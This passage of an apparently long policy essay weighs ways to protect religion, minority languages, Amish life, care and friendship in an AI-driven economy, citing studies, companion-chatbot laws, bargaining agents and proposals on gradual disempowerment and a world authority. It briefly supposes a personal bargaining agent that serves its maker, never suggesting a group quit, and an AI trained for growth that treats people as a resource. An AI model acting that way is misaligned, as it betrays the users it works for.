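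Two results suggest that states did not repeal their laws because religion was already weakening. Gruber and Hungerman found no significant drop in the two years before repeal, and the effect grew slightly stronger when they allowed for each state's existing trend. Membership also fell in church groups but not in other clubs. Religious giving fell by about $109 a year on average, a quarter of the usual amount, but this figure comes from only three repeals and is not statistically significant under the stricter of two tests.

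A fall in churchgoing does not by itself show that anyone was worse off, since people gained wages and shopping. But Gruber and Hungerman also found that people who had been religious drank more and used more drugs after repeal, and the gap in heavy drinking between religious and non-religious people shrank by about half. *Does Church Attendance Cause People to Vote?* (Gerber, Gruber and Hungerman, 2008) found that voter turnout fell by about one percentage point. *Opiates of the Masses?* (Giles, Hungerman and Oostrom, 2023) used the repeals to link lower religious practice to deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol. All three studies rely on overlapping sets of repeals, so they are not independent evidence.

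A shared day off also has a value that no shopkeeper can provide alone, because closing his own shop on Sundays doesn't make his friends' employers close too.

### A language that gained speakers

The Franco dictatorship kept Basque out of Spanish schools and public life. After democracy returned, the Basque Autonomous Community, a region of three provinces with its own parliament, made Basque an official language, paid for schools that teach in it and required it for many public jobs. EITB's *The number of Euskaldunes has doubled in 40 years* (2025) reports that the number of Basque speakers there has roughly doubled since the late 1980s. The Basque Tribune gives figures for fluent speakers over 16 in the whole Basque-speaking area:

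| Area | 1991 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque Autonomous Community (Spain) | 430,000 | 680,000 | +58% |
| Navarre (Spain) | 40,110 | 76,000 | +89% |
| Northern Basque Country (France) | 69,000 | 50,000 | -28% |
| Total | 539,110 | 806,000 | +50% |

France gives Basque no official status, and the French area was the only one to lose speakers. This supports the view that public policy made the difference, although the areas also differ in wealth and politics.

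A government can pay for teachers, but it cannot make friends speak to each other in the language they learned at school. Knowledge of Basque has grown much faster than its use. In the Autonomous Community, according to the magazine Argia, 74.5% of people aged 16 to 24 can speak Basque, up from 25% in 1991, but 44% of all speakers find Spanish easier. Researchers listening to street conversations across the whole Basque-speaking area heard Basque in only 12.6% of them in 2021, which Argia reports had barely changed since 2016. Families still matter a great deal. The Basque Government's *Significant data* puts the share of children who learn Basque at home at 94.9% if both parents speak it and 66.8% if only one does.

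### The Amish

The Amish are a Christian group, mostly in the United States, who restrict technology and travel by horse and buggy. Their numbers grow every year, which is evidence against the view that competition quickly eliminates groups with values that make them less competitive. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their North American population at 421,200, up 32% since 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as adults. If each couple had exactly five children and 85% stayed, an average of 4.25 children would replace every two parents, and the population would more than double in a generation. If only 40% stayed, two children would replace every two parents and growth would stop.

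According to Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, Amish churches restrict new devices most in schools and homes, where children grow up, and less further away. A church may forbid a woodworker to use power tools in his home workshop but allow a builder to use them on a distant site. This protects family life while letting members earn money from outsiders.

Competition still puts pressure on the rules. According to Peaceful Societies (2017), an Amish man who runs a food stand in Philadelphia defended mobile phones by telling a reporter, "You have to do what you have to do to stay in business." Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* describes an unspoken deal in which ministers preach against the internet but do little to stop business owners from using it, and the owners keep their computers out of the way or have non-Amish employees operate them. So far this has not led large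 numbers of Amish to leave the church. Greksa (2002) found that in one Ohio settlement, the share of adult children who left the church fell from about 30% of those born around 1928 to 5% of those born around 1967, even though most men had moved from farming to wage labour.

The Amish give up a lot for this success. Most leave school at about 14, and people who leave the church after baptism can lose close contact with their families, which must keep some members in the church who would rather leave. The Amish also depend on a larger society that protects their property, exempts them from some laws and buys their furniture. Families start many new settlements to find affordable farmland. If competition from machines raised the price of land, as it might in a fast-growing AI economy, even good rules about technologies such as the telephone would not keep farmland affordable.

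### Treaties for culture

Governments have also tried to protect culture by treaty. In 2003 UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, adopted a convention on "intangible" heritage such as songs, crafts and rituals. Countries that join agree to inventory their traditions and help communities keep them going. They can also nominate traditions for international lists, which now contain more than 700 entries. UNESCO's evaluators reported in 2013 that the convention had raised awareness, but that governments cared too much about the most prestigious list and made too little use of the one for traditions in urgent need of help. It is hard to tell whether listing a tradition keeps it alive, because governments tend to nominate traditions that already have organised supporters.

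A second convention, adopted in 2005, affirms governments' right to support their own films, books and music. But it does not change their obligations under other treaties, which limits its power in trade disputes. In 2009 the World Trade Organization ruled against Chinese restrictions on importing foreign films and books, although China had cited UNESCO's work on cultural diversity. The conventions give culture ministers an argument at home, but neither would do much to stop a popular AI product from displacing local music.

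### Income and ownership

If AI eliminated most wages, governments could pay everyone a basic income or give everyone shares in the companies that own the machines. Either policy would help protect goods that people produce for themselves once they have time and a secure home, such as friendships, family meals and carpentry done for pleasure. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion, or roughly a tenth of current GDP. If AI made the economy five times as large, the same payment would cost about 2% of GDP.

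People might not spend the free time together. Eva Vivalt and colleagues studied 1,000 Americans on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group and spent most of the extra time on leisure. But their friends were still at work, so the trial can't show how people would live if everyone had a secure income.

The payments could also be too easy to cut. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor halved the dividend during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. The example is partly reassuring, because Alaskans can vote and still receive a dividend. But people whose whole income came this way would have much more to lose, and the government would no longer need their taxes. Shares that people own outright would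 be harder to take away than a yearly payment, but poor people might sell theirs early.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, worry that a basic income would leave a "meaning vacuum", and they favour guaranteeing everyone a job instead. The jobs would be ones that markets undervalue, such as teaching, mental health support and restoring damaged land. Such jobs might preserve more of what people get from work than a basic income would, provided someone needs the work done. But O'Neill and colleagues also cite retired people, who often find purpose in family, learning and volunteering, as evidence that people can live well without employment. This suggests that the vacuum is avoidable, at least for people who have friends and an accepted role outside work.

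### Public money for culture and care

Public funding is best suited to goods that benefit many people but that no seller can charge for, such as Basque schools. It can also give people time to do skilled work that the market pays badly. In 2022 Ireland began paying 2,000 artists €325 a week, choosing them by lottery from eligible applicants so that researchers could compare them with artists who missed out. The recipients spent more time on their art. An official analysis estimated the benefits at €1.39 for every euro spent, and the government decided to make the scheme permanent. Much of that estimate came from putting a money value on the artists' improved wellbeing, so the figure is weak evidence of what audiences gained.

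Public money can also support care at home. In *A Flying Start?* (2015), Pedro Carneiro, Katrine Løken and Kjell Salvanes studied a 1977 reform in Norway that gave mothers four months of paid leave. Children born just after the reform were about two percentage points less likely to drop out of high school than those born just before it. The reform paid for mothers' time away from work rather than paying them by the hour for affection, which may be why it did not weaken their other motives for caring, as payment can.

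Baumol's cost disease could make these programmes more expensive compared with machine-made goods, but a richer society could afford the higher cost. A bigger danger is that officials would decide which culture deserves support. They might favour large, well-organised groups over small ones, or a version of a tradition that looks good to visitors over the one people practise at home.

### Keeping some work and some hours off the market

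A legal ban is most useful when people want to stop doing something but each would lose out by stopping alone, as with Sunday trading. It can also reserve a role for people when having a human provider is part of the service. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, although licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work.

O'Neill and colleagues would apply this principle more widely, using AI for dangerous and monotonous work and leaving teaching, care, art and research to people. Recent AI has made this more urgent. Across 417 occupations, they found that automation mainly threatened jobs people found unsatisfying, based on estimates from 2013. With estimates from 2023, this pattern weakened or even reversed, because language models can do parts of the work of teachers and therapists.

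Reserving these jobs for humans would deprive people of cheaper services. If a human therapist charges $150 an hour and a machine costs $2, many people in Illinois will get no therapy. They can also use a general chatbot that doesn't call its conversations therapy. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to look for ways around any limit on AI, and to have more reason to do so the more valuable the forbidden activity is. Sunday laws suggest that exemptions are also likely to accumulate until the rule looks absurd and loses public support.

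Rules are more likely to last when they protect something simple and visible. Germany's constitution still protects Sunday as a day of rest, and the country is rich even though most of its shops close that day. A rule that reserved every satisfying task for people would be far harder to define, and if it covered medicine, some patients might die waiting for a human doctor.

### Rules for companion chatbots

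Companion chatbots are among the first AI products that governments have regulated partly because of their possible effects on relationships. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a companion is a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding when someone talks about suicide. If companies know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has required regular reminders for users of all ages since November 2025.

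China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft went further than California's law. It would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and barred companies from designing services to replace users' social lives or make users dependent.

Some evidence suggests that companies respond to such rules. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised humanlike agents as the rules approached. Withdrawing a product may be safer for a company than redesigning it, but it also takes the product away from lonely adults who benefited from it. In the United States, Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its companions in November 2025, before California's SB 243 took effect. Families had already sued the company over teenagers' deaths, so the law can't be the only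 reason for the change.

It is unclear whether the rules make anyone less lonely. California does not require companies to report to the state until July 2027, and the reports will cover crisis referrals, not friendships. The reminders also seem poorly suited to the problem. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, people used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average, so a reminder every three hours would almost never have appeared. Reminders might help heavy users, who could be the people most at risk, but nobody has shown that they do.

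A more useful rule would require large companies to run trials in which some users take a month off from the product, then publish whether those users saw more of their friends. The trials would cost little compared with training a new model, and regulators could tighten the rules only for products that did harm. Companies might still move the same behaviour into a general assistant, so the rule would have to depend on what a system does, not how the company markets it.

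### Agents that bargain

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, proposes using AI to protect interests that markets ignore. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), he builds on Ronald Coase's point that people can settle many conflicts by private agreement if bargaining takes little enough time and money. Krier suggests everyone could have an AI agent that knows what they care about and negotiates with other people's agents.

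Suppose 40 households on a street each value quiet evenings at $5 a month, or $200 in total. A delivery firm earns an extra $120 a month by flying drones over the street after six o'clock. If the firm has the right to fly, the households could offer it $160 to stop, and everyone would gain. But if arranging the deal costs each household $4 worth of time, the $160 total exceeds the $80 gain from stopping the flights. Agents that did the same work for five cents per household would reduce the total to $2, making the deal worthwhile.

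Some obstacles remain even when bargaining is easy. Each household pays less if its agent claims not to mind the noise. The agents could agree that nobody pays unless all 40 households contribute $4, which makes every contribution decisive, but a single household that values quiet at only $3 would block the deal. If households that care less can pay less, everyone has a reason to pretend to care less. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general version of this problem for one buyer and one seller. When neither knows what the good is worth to the other and their possible values overlap, no voluntary system without outside money can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens.

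As with the town's librarians, the result also depends on who starts with the right and what people can afford. If the households had a right to quiet, the firm would have to pay them at least $200 to earn $120, so the street would stay quiet without any deal. Bargaining agents therefore need fair laws and a reasonable spread of income, and cannot replace them.

Agents could be especially good at helping people change together. The average student in the TikTok experiment would have paid to have everyone on campus quit TikTok, but needed to be paid to quit alone. Agents could ask students privately whether they would quit if 80% of their friends did, and announce the result only if enough said yes. Nobody would have to pay or put a price on a friendship. The most likely failure is that the agent would serve its maker. If TikTok's owner also provided the student's agent, the agent might never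 suggest quitting as a group.

### If other countries don't hold back

Kulveit and colleagues think several kinds of protection will have to be combined. They would start by measuring human influence, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, how many major business decisions AI makes, and how much of what people read and watch is still mainly human work. Governments could then require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise their participation in important industries. Kulveit and colleagues also want faster and more representative democratic processes, laws that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests.

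They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps and say nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing gradual disempowerment. More democracy may not be enough either, because voters could demand harmful things if AI had already changed their culture for the worse.

O'Neill and colleagues would change the goal of the whole economy. Like others in the post-growth movement, they think rich countries should pursue wellbeing within environmental limits instead of higher GDP. They argue that an AI trained to maximise growth may eventually treat people as just another resource. They want AI to "satisfice" instead, which means meeting several separate minimum standards without pushing any one goal to the extreme. They propose that governments cap the energy and computing power that AI uses, turn leading AI companies into non-profits and favour tools that people direct over agents that act alone.

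Like Ruan's minimum levels, these standards would stop a system from making up for lost friendships with better housing, but people would still have to choose which goods get a minimum. Caps on energy could stop machines from pricing people out of energy and land. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might one day help distribute goods by need instead of price. But a government that did this would gain great power over its citizens, and public votes might be a weak check if few voters understood the system's advice.

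The most serious objection to both sets of proposals is that a country which restrains itself may lose ground to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that success depends on international coordination. O'Neill and colleagues propose that countries develop AI together, perhaps in an institution like the physics laboratory CERN, but they do not explain what a restrained country should do if powerful rivals refuse to join.

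How much this objection matters depends on how much the restraint slows growth. In the earlier model, a state survives only while it is at least 80% as strong as the strongest. If strength grows in line with the economy, a country whose restraint lowers its growth from 3% to 2% while its rivals keep growing at 3% falls below that threshold after about 23 years. If restraint lowers its growth from 10% to 5% while its rivals keep growing at 10%, it does so after about five.

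Sunday closing, language schools and rules for companion chatbots would probably reduce a country's military or economic strength very little, so it can adopt them alone. Requiring a person to approve every important decision could weaken it far more, especially if AI were running rival economies at great speed. Countries would need to agree to that requirement together and have a way to check that others were following it. A country might also spend part of its gains from AI on defence while keeping machines out of its classrooms, much as the Amish allow technology on a building site that they forbid at home.

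### Competition and control

If international agreements failed, someone could try to restrain competition by force. Carlsmith, who thinks some restraint is probably necessary, says a world authority might, for example, ban people from creating agents with locust-like values, or limit military power, population growth, new technology and the settlement of space. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him.

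Worldwide restraint could let people keep goods such as languages, leisure and care for the weak without worrying that a harsher rival would overtake them. Carlsmith notes that the world may also need an authority that can enforce restraint for other reasons, for example to stop people from building weapons that could destroy everything or creating beings in order to make them suffer.

But supporters of such an authority might not get the one they wanted. It could become totalitarian, or merely incompetent, and protect itself from new ideas as guilds and monopolies have done. It might lock in one group's values before people could improve them. Carlsmith also doubts that complete control is possible, because competition continues at every level, including inside the authority. Even a government that began with good values could slowly start seeking power for its own sake.

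A world of free competition might also be better than it first appears, since consciousness could survive in it and constant change could produce great variety. Carlsmith still thinks such a world could be so bad that nobody should just let it happen. Leaving things to the market also wouldn't guarantee that people's values stayed open to change. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* reports that, at the 2025 workshop, Tianyi Qiu presented work on how language models and their users can keep reinforcing each other's beliefs until those beliefs are hard to change.

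The choice depends on how likely control is to go well and how bad it would be if it didn't. Let $G$ be the value of a future with good control, $B$ the value of one with bad control and $C$ the value of free competition. If $p$ is the chance that control goes well, restraint is better when:

$$pG + (1-p)B > C$$

Suppose $G$ is 1 and $C$ is 0.4. If bad control is worth nothing, restraint is better when $p$ is above 40%. If bad control is as bad as good control is good, so that $B$ is -1, $p$ has to be above 70%. Someone who expects defence to be easier than attack in space might put $C$ at 0.8, and so want at least an 80% chance of success even if bad control were worth nothing. People who agree about what they value can therefore disagree sharply about how much power to give a world authority.

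A questioner at Carlsmith's talk suggested that people with different values could agree to tolerate one another and forbid only agents that want growth for its own sake. Carlsmith answered that people would still have to deal with the other disadvantages that good values can face, but that the problem gets easier as the list of dangerous values gets shorter. An authority that enforced one narrow ban would need less power than one that managed the whole economy, though it would still have to inspect every powerful AI system.

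A world authority is also poorly suited to protecting most of the goods that people want to keep. The Basque government could adapt its schools to three provinces, and Amish churches make their own decisions about telephones. Local protection of this kind needs outside help only to keep land affordable and to hold off stronger powers. Central control can do great harm to the same goods. Spanish schools excluded Basque under Franco, but his rule lasted less than forty years. A world authority with no rivals could control every school at once and might last much longer.
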